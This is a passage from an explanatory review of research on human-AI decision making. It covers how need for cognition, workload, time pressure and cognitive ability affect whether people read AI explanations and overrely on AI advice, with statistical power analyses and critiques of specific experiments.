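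Suppose that N people rate a tool. Half are high in need for cognition and half low, and half of each group see explanations. Let σ be the standard deviation of the ratings within each of the four cells. To estimate the average effect of explanations, researchers subtract the mean of one half of the sample from the mean of the other half. The standard error, which measures how much this estimate would vary by chance from study to study, is

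√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

To estimate the moderation (b3), they subtract the effect among low scorers from the effect among high scorers. This takes four means, each from only a quarter of the sample, so the standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The moderation therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. If it is also half as large, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter as big. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so researchers need 4² = 16 times as many people to match the average effect's ratio.

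The multiple depends on the size of the moderation. In each invented example below, explanations raise the average rating by 0.4 and σ is 1. Detecting that average effect with 80 percent power takes 196 people. The last column shows how many people it takes to detect the moderation.

| Effect on low scorers | Effect on high scorers | Moderation | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 3,136 |
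| 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 784 |
| 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 196 |

The first row shows a realistic possibility, in which explanations help both groups but help high scorers somewhat more. A study of 196 people would detect this difference in benefit only about 11 percent of the time. To be significant, the estimated difference would have to exceed 0.56, nearly three times the true difference. The usual sample is large enough only in the last row, where explanations do nothing for low scorers.

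The loan study was even less able to detect moderation because its groups were unequal, with about 48 people seeing AI advice without an explanation and 192 seeing it with one. If we treat each person's average as one observation, the study had an 80 percent chance of detecting moderation only if the effect of explanations differed between high and low scorers by at least about 0.9 standard deviations. In the playlist study, each person used both versions, which removes some noise. But with 71 people, the same chance of detection would still have required the effect to differ between high and low scorers by about two thirds of a standard deviation of the change in a person's rating.

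Low power can also lead studies to find opposite effects. If the true moderation is only 0.05, a study of 196 people will rarely find a significant result, and about 31 percent of the significant results will have the wrong sign. This could explain some of the conflict between studies, even if the trait has the same effect everywhere.

A sample of 3,136 is about eleven times as large as the loan study's. Few teams could recruit that many people alone, but several could by pooling their data. They would need to use the same questionnaire, keep full scores, include a group without explanations and agree on which outcome to measure. To find out whether people who enjoy thinking prefer explanations, they should also measure whether people open them.

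## How do cognitive load and time pressure change the demand for explanations?

A loan officer may ignore an AI tool's explanations on a Monday with forty files and read them on a quiet Friday, even though his need for cognition score is the same on both days. Researchers who observe him only on Monday could wrongly conclude that he isn't interested in explanations, when he was just too busy to give them his attention.

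A complicated application, a long explanation and a deadline can each use up Paul's attention. But an explanation can also save him effort. If he can read in one sentence which of an applicant's debts the tool counted, he may not have to search through months of bank statements. A heavier load could therefore make people want explanations less, because they have little attention to spare, or more, because they need the help.

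### Mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran maze experiments that varied the difficulty of the task separately from the difficulty of the explanation. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to. Easy mazes were 10 by 10 squares, medium ones 25 by 25, and hard ones 50 by 50. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 percent of the time. Some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could find the error by following the route instead of solving the maze.

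In the first experiment, with 340 people, the highlighted route reduced overreliance on hard mazes but made no clear difference on easy or medium ones, as the cost-benefit account predicts. The estimates appear to be in log-odds, which would mean that the odds of following a wrong suggestion on hard mazes were about 5.7 times as high without the route (95 percent credible interval 2.4 to 16).

The evidence that explanations help on hard mazes is stronger than the evidence that they help more on hard mazes than on other mazes. On easy mazes, the interval for the same odds ratio runs from about 0.2 to 9, so the route could have helped a great deal or done harm. The experiment's hypotheses also included no direct comparison of the route's effect across difficulty levels.

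The second experiment varied how much effort it took to check the AI's suggestion. Another 170 people got the AI's route as written directions, such as "left, up, right", and had to trace it themselves. On medium and hard mazes, their odds of following a wrong suggestion were about five times as high as those of people who saw the route highlighted. They did no better than people who got no explanation, even though the directions contained everything they needed to find the error.

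Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors even easier to see by turning the route blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion, but this result covers only about 45 decisions. Designers can seldom use the method, because a tool that could mark its own errors could usually avoid them.

Written explanations do not always take this much effort to use. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. People who read explanations written by a language model corrected 47.5 percent of the AI's wrong answers, still less than half, compared with 27.5 percent for people who saw only its predictions. They also accepted more of its right answers (89.2 against 62.5 percent). A written argument can supply some of the reasoning that a logic question requires,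 whereas people given a list of turns still have to work through the maze themselves.

### What people gave up for an explanation

Higher pay also reduced overreliance. When 114 people solved hard mazes for either 1 cent or 50 cents per correct answer, their odds of following a wrong suggestion were about 2.5 times as high at the lower rate.

In their last experiment, Vasconcelos and colleagues measured how much pay 76 people would give up for an explanation. Participants could do a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits, or with an explanation as well for fewer credits, starting at 50. If someone accepted, the next offer fell to 25, and if they refused, it rose to 75. After five choices, the researchers took the gap between the final offer and 100 credits as the value of the explanation to that person.

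People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted route on medium mazes than on easy ones, so demand for explanations rose when the task was harder. Demand fell when the explanation was harder to follow. On medium mazes, people gave up about 19 fewer credits for written directions than for a highlighted route. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth 10 cents on medium mazes, and nobody was under time pressure. The experiment is still unusual in measuring demand by what people gave up.

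Need for cognition did not clearly change the effect of explanations on hard mazes, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large difference in either direction. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that hard mazes led most people to overrely on the AI, whatever their need for cognition. That seems more likely for people who saw only a suggestion, because those who saw the route overrelied much less.

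In an unplanned analysis of medium mazes, the route reduced overreliance less among people with higher need for cognition. They may have checked the AI's suggestions even without the route, which would fit the prediction that the trait matters most when checking takes moderate effort. But participants filled in the questionnaire after the mazes, so a frustrating session could have affected their answers about enjoying difficult problems.

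### Brief or complete

Ahn and colleagues had people rank six explanations that differed in how much information they contained. The complete version listed all the causes, and another was a counterfactual. Of the two contrastive versions, one compared the person with someone who got the opposite result, and the other with their own earlier situation. The last two described people who got the same result, one briefly and one in full.

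Overall, people preferred the complete explanation and rated it the most sufficient, understandable, trustworthy and useful. But people who imagined being refused a loan preferred the counterfactual and the comparison with a successful applicant. For a predicted traffic delay, a comparison with the user's normal journey did about as well as the complete explanation.

Ratings of cognitive load help explain why people might prefer an explanation that takes more work. Ahn and colleagues distinguished the difficulty of the information itself (intrinsic load), the effort caused by its presentation (extraneous load) and the effort that goes into understanding it (germane load). People found it harder to pick out the important information in the complete explanation than in most of the others, but said it helped them most to understand the decision. The counterfactual, which contained the least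 information, was among the easiest to take in.

People with more education found the complete version more understandable. Otherwise, neither demographics nor decision-making style significantly predicted how people rated the presentation or how much it helped them understand. In written comments, 13 people disliked comparisons of any kind and 14 disliked being compared with others, so some people may reject a short explanation because of what it says rather than the effort it takes.

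These preferences may not hold for people under strain. Participants generally found the information manageable and had no other work to do. Someone who ranks the complete explanation first in a survey might want only one sentence when a customer is waiting.

### Automatic or on demand

Putting a long explanation behind a button lets busy people ignore it, but this control may not improve understanding. Nizette, Hammedi and colleagues (2024), in *Why should I trust you?*, expected brief explanations and control over the display to help non-experts understand an AI service better, but their experiments supported neither expectation.

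In the first study, 249 people used a fictitious website that recommended health plans. Those who got a 120-word explanation felt they understood the system slightly better than those who got a 55-word one, and they did not report feeling more tired. In the second study, 235 people received a car insurance recommendation with an explanation of either 53 or 398 words. Some saw the explanation automatically, while others had to press a button to read it. The table shows how well participants felt they understood the system, on a scale from 1 to 5.

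| | 53 words | 398 words |
|---|---|---|
| Shown automatically | 3.62 | 3.88 |
| Shown on demand | 3.64 | 3.59 |

The extra detail helped only when the explanation appeared automatically. This may be because many people who had to press a button to see the explanation never did, so its length could not affect them. If half of them pressed it, and the detail helped those people as much as it helped the automatic group, the average gain would fall from 0.26 to 0.13 points. With about 59 people in each group, chance could easily hide a gain that small. People who pressed the button may also have skimmed the longer text. People can feel well informed by a 398-word explanation and still be unable to spot a mistake in it.

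Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge a language model's answers to 15 critical-thinking questions. The answers, including their step-by-step reasoning, were 42 to 150 words long. In seven answers, the researchers had changed the conclusion so that it no longer followed from the reasoning. Participants correctly rejected an estimated 54 percent of the wrong answers of medium length, compared with 25 percent of the short ones and 31 percent of the long ones.

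Short reasoning may give people too little to check, and long reasoning may tire them before they reach the conclusion. But with seven wrong answers divided among three lengths, each estimate comes from only a few questions, and the errors in the medium-length answers might have been easier to notice. The confidence intervals for medium and long answers also overlap (36 to 71 percent and 17 to 49 percent), so the results are a poor basis for choosing a word count.

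### Difficulty in real conversations

Outside the laboratory, people can ask again when an AI's answer confuses them. Wang, Bilal and Zaman (2026), in *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand*, looked for signs of difficulty in more than 84,000 conversations with ChatGPT and Gemini about money or health. They counted two: users repeating or rephrasing an earlier request, and users asking for clarification after misunderstanding the AI. The study covered AI answers in general, not only explanations of an AI's output.

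Longer answers were associated with more difficulty only in some cases. In conversations about money, each additional word in the average answer was associated with 0.3 percent lower odds of a repeated request, or about 26 percent lower odds for 100 additional words. Varied vocabulary was also associated with fewer repeated requests, but mainly when answers were short. Longer answers were associated with fewer requests for clarification when information density was low, but more when it was high.

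The user's goal also mattered. In the conversations about money, users who wanted to learn about a subject had about 2.6 times the odds of asking for clarification, while those looking up a simple fact had about 25 percent lower odds. As in the maze results, people sought more help when the task demanded more thought.

The researchers could not observe cognitive load directly. A user who is overwhelmed and gives up leaves the same record as one who understood everything. Longer answers might be followed by fewer repeated requests because they are clearer, or because some readers stop trying. The researchers also did not measure users' need for cognition, so they cannot distinguish people who enjoy asking questions from people who were confused by the answer.

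### The clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2023) asked people to prescribe medicines to imaginary aliens by applying a set of rules to the aliens' symptoms. A simulated AI recommended the best medicine 60 percent of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20 percent of the time, and a wrong one the remaining 20 percent. Its explanation named an intermediate symptom that led to the recommendation, which people could check against the rules.

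In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Half saw no timers, and the others saw two countdown timers, one for the session and one for the recommended 60 seconds per alien. Some people got the AI's recommendation and explanation immediately, some got them only after giving their own answer, and some had no help. The table leaves out a group that got a random mix. Overreliance here includes accepting either a wrong or an inferior medicine, and an inferior medicine earns half credit for accuracy.

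| Help from the AI | Seconds per alien, without → with timers | Accuracy | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 → 44 | .66 → .51 | n/a |
| At once | 76 → 41 | .77 → .74 | .41 → .59 |
| After a first answer | 79 → 55 | .79 → .76 | .36 → .44 |

The timers made everyone faster. Among people who got help at once, overreliance rose significantly, but accuracy hardly changed because the AI was usually right. Accuracy fell much more among people without help. A hurried person may therefore have good reason to want an AI's recommendation but little time for its explanation.

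Both groups had the same 20 minutes, and people with timers could exceed the 60 seconds without penalty. Those who got help at once still averaged only 41 seconds per alien, perhaps because they wanted to treat more aliens. At the average speeds, someone with timers would treat about 29 aliens instead of 16 and earn about 22 points for accuracy instead of 12, but would also accept about seven inferior or wrong recommendations instead of three. Whether working faster is worthwhile depends on how much harm a bad prescription does.

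The experiment gives only indirect evidence about demand for explanations. Everyone who got a recommendation also got an explanation, and Swaroop and colleagues did not separate the time people spent reading it from the time they spent on the rules. People might have kept reading the explanations and stopped checking the rules.

Need for cognition did not significantly predict who overrelied. The researchers report a marginal link among people without timers, with higher scorers overrelying less (r = −.31, p = .10). These figures are inconsistent, since an ordinary correlation of that size in about 130 people would have a p-value well below .001. The researchers measured the trait with only four questions, and they suggest that the game-like task may have motivated even people who don't usually enjoy thinking.

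### Memory load and a shortcut toolbar

An earlier experiment compared load and need for cognition more precisely, although it did not involve AI explanations. In *The Influence of Personality Traits and Cognitive Load* (2017), Gajos and Chauncey studied a menu that copied recently used commands to a toolbar. Taking a command from the toolbar was faster than finding it in the menu, but people first had to check whether it was there. Deciding whether to check the toolbar is like deciding whether to look at an explanation, since looking takes some effort but may save more.

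In the study, 16,373 online volunteers remembered up to six letters and digits while they worked. When the toolbar held the command they needed, people with nothing to remember used it 80.8 percent of the time, and people with six symbols to remember used it 78.9 percent of the time. The difference by need for cognition was much larger. Among the 4,866 people who answered the personality questions, use was 70.6 percent for those with the lowest need for cognition, 72.9 percent for those with middling scores, and 81.6 percent for those with the highest. The lowest group had only 45 people, but the difference between the middle and highest groups was also much larger than the effect of the memory task.

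The trait mattered more than the load in this task, and the researchers found no interaction between the two. This looks like the additive version of the motivation-opportunity-ability framework, in which interest has the same effect on busy people as on others. But a load that barely changes behavior is a weak test of that version. Remembering six symbols may also interfere little with glancing at a toolbar, though it could interfere a good deal with reading a paragraph about debt ratios.

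### Short of attention or not interested

What Paul does when his workload falls shows whether he is short of attention or uninterested. Suppose he opens 10 percent of explanations on busy mornings and 55 percent on quiet afternoons, while a colleague opens 10 percent and 12 percent. Paul skips explanations mostly because he is short of attention at the time, so a lighter workload or a shorter explanation should help him. The colleague skips them for a more lasting reason, though not necessarily a dislike of thinking.

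This test works only if the applications are comparable. If the bank handles its simplest loans in the afternoon, Paul has less reason to read then, and the comparison will understate the effect of his workload. A better test would randomly assign similar files to busy and quiet periods and record what each officer opens.

The effects of time pressure can also outlast the deadline. In a smaller experiment with 159 people, Swaroop and colleagues switched timers on and off every five minutes. People who began without timers worked faster once the timers appeared and stayed fast after the timers were gone. An officer who learned the job in a rush might likewise keep skipping explanations in quiet weeks, and the bank could mistake the habit for a preference. Researchers should therefore observe people before the pressure starts, or long enough afterward for the habit to fade.

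Consistent behavior within one session does not establish a preference. In both experiments, people who overrelied more than most in the first half tended to do so in the second half. But when the first five minutes of the smaller experiment had no timers, behavior in those minutes did not predict who would overrely later. That test included only 41 people, so it could have missed a real link. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that someone who checks the AI carefully when they have time will also do so in a hurry.

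## Does cognitive ability change what people want and gain from explanations?

Paul may have a free afternoon and enjoy thinking, but still lack the ability to notice that one of the loan tool's reasons is wrong. Researchers measure ability with tests of fluid intelligence or cognitive reflection, or by how well someone does the task without help (task ability). In the survey by Liebherr and colleagues, working memory, another kind of ability, was unrelated to how important people said explanations were. Other abilities might still affect how much detail people want, which is different from whether they can use it.

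### How much detail people want

In one puzzle from the cognitive reflection test, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many people first think it is 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The ball costs 5 cents. To get this right, people have to doubt their first answer and then do the sum, so the score reflects both motivation and ability.

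Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) used the Cognitive Reflection Test to study how people react to explanations of consumer products. High scorers, whom they call "explanation fiends", wanted detailed explanations of how a product works. Low scorers, the "explanation foes", felt they understood a product less after a detailed explanation than after a rough one, and they liked the product less.

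A press release, *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, new study says* (2012), describes the four experiments. In the first, 127 people read about four products at different levels of detail. Low scorers felt they understood the products best with less detail, and high scorers with the most. In the second, 223 people considered paying extra for a product with a special feature. More detail about the feature made high scorers more willing to pay extra, but low scorers were most willing when the detail was superficial. In the third, this pattern appeared only for details about how a product works.

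The fourth experiment suggests that low scorers were content with little detail partly because they overestimated their own understanding. After reading a shallow explanation, some participants had to explain the product themselves. Low scorers then realized how little they understood, and the price they would pay fell from about $8 to less than $6. The price high scorers would pay rose from less than $6 to about $8.50. Fernbach and Sloman think people pay more when they feel they understand a product. That fits the low scorers but not the high scorers, whose ratings of their own understanding did not change.

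Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, tested a similar idea on AI explanations. They showed 216 Americans pairs of explanations for why an AI had refused someone a loan or shown someone an advertisement. The explanations differed in format, in the number of features they listed (three or six), and in how specific those features were. For an advertisement, a specific feature might be a visit to basketballnews.com, and a general one might be a visit to sports websites.

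For loans, people who did better on the cognitive reflection test preferred specific features more strongly. The table shows how often a typical person would choose the specific explanation over an otherwise similar one, based on the researchers' coefficients.

| Cognitive reflection score | Chooses the specific loan explanation |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation below average | 57 percent |
| Average | 66 percent |
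| One standard deviation above average | 75 percent |

A second study, with 960 people, found the same link whether the AI had granted or refused the loan, and whether the loan was for a laptop or a house. The link is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But the scores did not predict whether people preferred six features to three in either study, so reflective people may want more precise reasons rather than a larger number of them.

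The scores also did not clearly predict preferences for advertisements, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a link as strong as the one for loans. Participants chose on behalf of an imaginary customer, so their answers partly reflect what they thought other people wanted. And the test depends heavily on skill with numbers, which could itself make precise financial details more appealing.

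Ramon and colleagues treat the test as a measure of cognitive style, a person's habitual way of processing information. In *The Role of Cognitive Styles for Explainable AI*, Riefle, Hemmer and colleagues (2024) report an experiment with 210 people on how rational and intuitive styles affect understanding of an AI model with different types of explanation. They conclude that designers should tailor explanations to users' styles, but the sample is small for testing whether that would help. Even with only two types of explanation and two equal groups of users, a study of 210 people would have an 80 percent chance of detecting that style changes the effect of explanation type only if that effect differed between the groups by about 0.8 standard deviations. A rational style, like need for cognition, is also a tendency rather than an ability.

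People who think carefully may check more without reaching different decisions. *The Behavioural Reflection Test* (2026) did not involve AI explanations, but it found that more reflective people were more likely to plan to verify a contested claim. Reflection predicted none of the five decision outcomes. The study suggests that its scenarios may have allowed more than one sensible decision, so researchers need tasks with right answers to find out whether ability improves decisions.

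### A chatbot with planted errors

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, ran three experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants solved seven reworded cognitive reflection puzzles, most of them with a chatbot available on the same screen. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, each with a short rationale. Participants could consult it as much as they liked or not at all.

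In Study 1, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. People working alone solved 45.8 percent of the puzzles. Those with the chatbot solved 71.0 percent when it was set to be right and 31.5 percent when it was set to be wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles, and when they did, they followed its right answers 92.7 percent of the time and its wrong ones 79.8 percent of the time. Access to the chatbot raised people's average confidence in their answers from 65 to 77 percent, even though about half of its answers were wrong.

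Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. But they observed only the final answers, so they couldn't distinguish someone who examined the rationale and found it convincing from someone who never read it.

After the puzzles, participants completed a five-item need for cognition scale and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence. The table shows how the odds of each behavior changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in each trait. An odds ratio below 1 means the behavior was less common among people with higher scores.

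| Behavior in Study 1 | Need for cognition | Fluid intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting the chatbot | 0.65 (0.45 to 0.93) | 0.70 (0.48 to 1.02) |
| Solving a puzzle when the chatbot was set to be wrong | 1.86 (1.26 to 2.75) | 1.96 (1.33 to 2.88) |
| Following a wrong answer after consulting | 0.74 (0.36 to 1.51) | 0.23 (0.12 to 0.44) |

People higher in need for cognition consulted the chatbot less and did better when it was set to give wrong answers. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably better at rejecting a wrong answer (p = .41), whereas people with higher fluid intelligence were much better at this.

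This suggests that people who enjoy thinking may avoid errors by solving the puzzles themselves, while people who reason well may avoid them by noticing what is wrong with the AI's answer. If so, a bank could not rely on an officer's enjoyment of thinking to protect against a convincing but mistaken rationale.

### Why two separate tests do not prove a difference

As in the experiment on songs and cameras, one significant and one nonsignificant result do not establish a difference. In the first row of the table, the link with consulting was significant for need for cognition (p = .019) but not for fluid intelligence (p = .062). The two odds ratios are almost the same, so this row does not show that only need for cognition matters.

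The estimates for following wrong answers are further apart, but the one for need for cognition is very imprecise. If someone has an 80 percent chance of following a wrong answer, the estimated chance for a person one standard deviation higher in fluid intelligence is 48 percent (interval 32 to 64 percent). For a person one standard deviation higher in need for cognition, it is 75 percent (interval 59 to 86 percent). The results are therefore consistent with need for cognition having a substantial protective effect or none.

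To find out whether the effects differ, researchers have to test the difference itself. On the logarithmic scale of Shaw and Nave's model, the coefficients are −0.30 for need for cognition and −1.49 for fluid intelligence, each with a standard error of 0.36. If we treat the two estimates as independent, which is roughly right because the traits were only weakly correlated, the difference of 1.19 has a standard error of

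√(0.36² + 0.36²) ≈ 0.51

This gives a p-value of about .02, which would be fairly good evidence if Shaw and Nave had planned the comparison, but is weaker evidence when a reader picks the comparison out of a table because it looks striking.

Participants also chose whether to consult the chatbot, which complicates comparisons among those who did. People high in need for cognition might consult it only when they can't solve a puzzle themselves. They would then struggle to recognize a wrong answer, which could hide a real tendency to check the AI's answers more carefully.

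### Time pressure, rewards and the pooled results

In Study 2, all 485 participants could consult the chatbot on every puzzle except one, which they solved alone, and 228 of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Neither need for cognition (p = .16) nor fluid intelligence (p = .48) predicted whether people followed the chatbot after consulting it. This does not necessarily contradict Study 1, because the analysis appears to combine the chatbot's right and wrong answers. If able people follow right answers more and wrong ones less, the two tendencies can cancel out. Time pressure did not significantly change the effect of either trait.

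Shaw and Nave also compared the 315 people who used the chatbot at least twice with the 170 who used it once or never. The frequent users scored lower on need for cognition (3.36 versus 3.57) and about the same on fluid intelligence. The t-value for the difference in need for cognition was 6.2, but the test has about 2,400 degrees of freedom, which is only possible with 485 people if it counts each person several times. Counting each person once would reduce the t-value to roughly 2.4. In a separate regression, the link between need for cognition and using the chatbot was not significant (p = .10).

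In Study 3, some of the 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3 percent of the wrong chatbot answers they consulted, compared with 20.0 percent among participants without rewards or feedback. Such a small payment cannot raise intelligence, so many people must have been able to reject more wrong answers than they usually did. The feedback may have mattered more than the money because participants learned from it that the chatbot made mistakes, which makes checking more worthwhile in the cost-benefit account.

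The pooled analysis of all three studies undermines the neat division between motive and ability. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time, rejected it and solved the puzzle 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1 percent of the time. Shaw and Nave compared the first two outcomes. An increase of one standard deviation in need for cognition multiplied the odds of following the wrong answer by 0.46, and the same increase in fluid intelligence multiplied them by 0.37. Both effects are clearly significant, but the difference between them is not (p is about .37, by the same rough calculation as before).

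Both traits seem to protect people partly, and the data do not establish that ability protects them more. Across the three studies, the odds of solving a puzzle were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was set to be right as when it was set to be wrong. One standard deviation more need for cognition would reduce that factor to about 13, and one standard deviation more fluid intelligence would reduce it to about 11. Trust in AI had a larger effect, with one standard deviation more raising the factor to about 45.

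The chatbot ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and Shaw and Nave planted its errors. Their results are therefore evidence about how people respond to a wrong answer with a plausible reason, not about how often current models give one. The chatbot always gave a rationale with its answers, so the experiments cannot show whether the explanations helped or harmed anyone.

### People who would have been wrong anyway

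The wrong answers in these experiments were the ones that come to mind first. A participant who answers that the ball costs 10 cents may have copied the chatbot, or may have thought of 10 cents independently and then seen the chatbot give the same answer. People with lower fluid intelligence probably make such mistakes more often without help. Part of the link between fluid intelligence and following wrong answers could therefore reflect skill at the puzzles rather than at judging the AI.

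Researchers can separate the two by asking for an answer before the AI gives its own. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024) asked 274 people to identify birds in 12 photographs, using reference pictures of each species. Participants named the species, saw an AI's suggestion, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on seven of the photographs.

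One group saw only the suggestion. Another also saw a feature-based explanation, which highlighted the parts of the photograph that had counted most. A third saw an example-based explanation, two similar photographs from the AI's training data, and a fourth saw similar photographs with highlighting. Casolin and colleagues then calculated two rates for each person:

mistakes corrected = switches to the AI's right answer / cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right

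right answers kept = right answers kept / cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong

People who saw examples corrected more of their mistakes than people who saw only highlighting, but they kept fewer of their right answers than people who saw no explanation. Examples thus seem to have made people more willing to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong. No type of explanation was clearly better than none for either correcting mistakes or keeping right answers.

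A newer experiment had a similar result. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people made the appropriate choice about whether to follow the AI 61.8 percent of the time when they saw only its overall advice, 63.9 percent when they also saw explanations, and 66.9 percent when the advice was also broken down by type of data. People did better with more information because they followed the AI more often, and it was right 75 percent of the time. They did not get better at telling right advice from wrong.

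### Skill at the task

Following the AI more often helps people who are less accurate than the AI and can harm those who are more accurate. Casolin and colleagues split participants at the AI's accuracy, 58 percent. In all four groups, people below that level improved after seeing the AI's suggestion. People at or above it improved only when they saw no explanation, and the evidence for that was weak (the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 10 percentage points).

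It would be easy to conclude that explanations suit weaker performers and hinder stronger ones. But the same pattern can arise even if explanations affect everyone's behavior in exactly the same way. Let a be a person's first accuracy, C the share of mistakes they correct and K the share of right answers they keep. If the AI is right 58 percent of the time and its errors are unrelated to the person's, the change in accuracy is

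(1 − a) × 0.58 × C − a × 0.42 × (1 − K)

The first part is the person's gain from correct suggestions, and the second is their loss from wrong ones. The table applies each group's average rates to two invented participants, who start at 40 percent and 75 percent.

| Explanation | Mistakes corrected (C) | Right answers kept (K) | Change from 40 percent | Change from 75 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
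| None | 41.1 percent | 88.8 percent | +12 points | +2 points |
| Feature-based | 33.1 percent | 83.7 percent | +9 points | 0 points |
| Example-based | 49.0 percent | 79.3 percent | +14 points | +1 point |
| Combined | 50.4 percent | 72.7 percent | +13 points | −1 point |

The weaker participant gains a good deal in every row, while the stronger one gains noticeably only in the row without an explanation. The two behave identically within each row, so their gains differ only because the weaker participant has more mistakes for the AI to correct and fewer right answers to lose. Casolin and colleagues likewise attribute the gains of low-ability participants to advice that was more accurate than the participants' own answers.

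To learn whether ability changes how people use explanations, we have to compare participants' rates of correcting mistakes and of keeping right answers. Among high-ability participants, those who saw examples corrected more of their mistakes than those who saw only highlighting, but kept fewer of their right answers. Casolin and colleagues did not find these differences among low-ability participants. However, they describe the high-ability differences as weak, and they did not test directly whether the two ability groups differed from each other.

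The rates are also very noisy for individuals. Someone whose initial accuracy is 75 percent makes three mistakes in 12 photographs, and the AI will be right on about two of them, so that person's rate of corrected mistakes depends on about two decisions. Casolin and colleagues assigned a rate of 50 percent to anyone who had no relevant cases, which could make real differences between people harder to detect.

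Skill may also make some explanations more persuasive. Casolin and colleagues cite earlier research by Morrison and colleagues on the same kind of task, in which bird experts were more easily misled when the AI supported a wrong suggestion with matching examples. An expert can see how closely two birds resemble each other and may take the resemblance as proof. Ehsan and colleagues similarly found that technical training made students more impressed by numbers that explained little.

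Understanding what an AI is doing does not prevent this either. In the second part of the experiment, participants had to guess the AI's suggestion from its explanation. When the AI was wrong, good examples made their guesses about 34 percentage points more accurate than good highlighting did. Yet in the first part, examples had not helped people reject wrong suggestions. Similarly, a loan officer might see exactly which past applicants the tool used for comparison without realizing that they were a poor comparison.

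High task ability may partly reflect effort. Everyone had reference pictures, so a patient person could do well without knowing anything about birds. Casolin and colleagues suggest that their high-ability participants may have been more engaged with the task, and therefore with the explanations. Separating ability from motive would require measuring both, as Shaw and Nave did, and recording a first answer, as Casolin and colleagues did.

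### Feeling able

People decide whether they need help based on how able they feel, which may differ from how able they are. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), people who were more confident in their own planning asked for AI advice less often, and when they did get advice, their final plans resembled it slightly less. People who were more confident in the AI followed its advice slightly more closely.

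Confidence could make people of any ability ignore useful explanations, including less able people who badly need them. It could also partly explain why Shaw and Nave's participants with high need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, since Cau and Spano found that such people tend to be more confident. If Ines skips the loan tool's explanations because she feels sure of herself, the bank can check whether her confidence is justified by asking her to judge some old applications without the tool and comparing her decisions with what happened to the loans.

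## Does making people think before they accept AI advice help everyone?

Testing every loan officer's skill and confidence takes time, so a bank might prefer to redesign its tool to make everyone think before accepting advice. The tool could hide its recommendation until the officer has made a decision, or keep the "accept" button inactive for half a minute. Designs that interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice are called cognitive forcing functions. They have helped people reject wrong advice in some experiments. Several researchers say people high in need for cognition benefit most, but the evidence for this is weak.

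### From clinics to AI advice

The idea comes from medicine, where doctors often make diagnostic errors because they put information together badly rather than because they lack knowledge. Medical schools can warn them about common biases in advance, but a forcing function acts during the diagnosis, for example by requiring the doctor to complete a checklist, take a "diagnostic time-out" or explicitly rule out another disease. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) cites studies in which forcing functions improved diagnoses more than education did.

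They applied the method to AI advice using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. In their view, people rarely examine each AI explanation and instead decide whether to follow the AI based on a general impression of its competence. A forcing function should turn people's attention to the case at hand.

Buçinca and colleagues tested this with 199 Americans on Mechanical Turk. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. They chose the ingredient from about ten options and the replacement from about ten others, so someone guessing would get the ingredient right 10 percent of the time and both choices right 1 percent of the time.

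A simulated AI listed the ingredients it recognized and suggested replacements for the one highest in carbohydrates. Its explanation gave how much each replacement would reduce carbohydrates and how similar its flavor would be. For a quarter of the meals, the AI failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. People could catch this error by comparing the picture with the AI's list.

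The study tested three forcing designs. In the on-demand design, people had to click a button to see the AI's suggestion and explanation. In the answer-first design, they made their own choice, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answer. In the third design, they waited 30 seconds with a message on the screen that the AI was processing the image. Two other designs showed the advice immediately, and a sixth offered no AI help. Each participant worked with two randomly chosen designs.

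| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the main source, all meals | 42 percent | 56 percent | 57 percent |
| Found the main source, AI wrong | 49 percent | 8 percent | 27 percent |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17 percent | 35 percent | 33 percent |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18 percent | 3 percent | 9 percent |

When the AI was wrong, immediate advice lowered the share of people who found the main source by 41 percentage points. Making people think before accepting the advice recovered 19 of those points. The three designs for doing this did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a waiting period to asking people to answer first.

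Forcing made almost no difference to accuracy across all meals. A gain of 19 points on a quarter of the meals should have raised the overall figure by almost 5 points, but it rose by only 1. Forcing therefore seems to have lowered accuracy by about 5 points on the meals where the AI was right:

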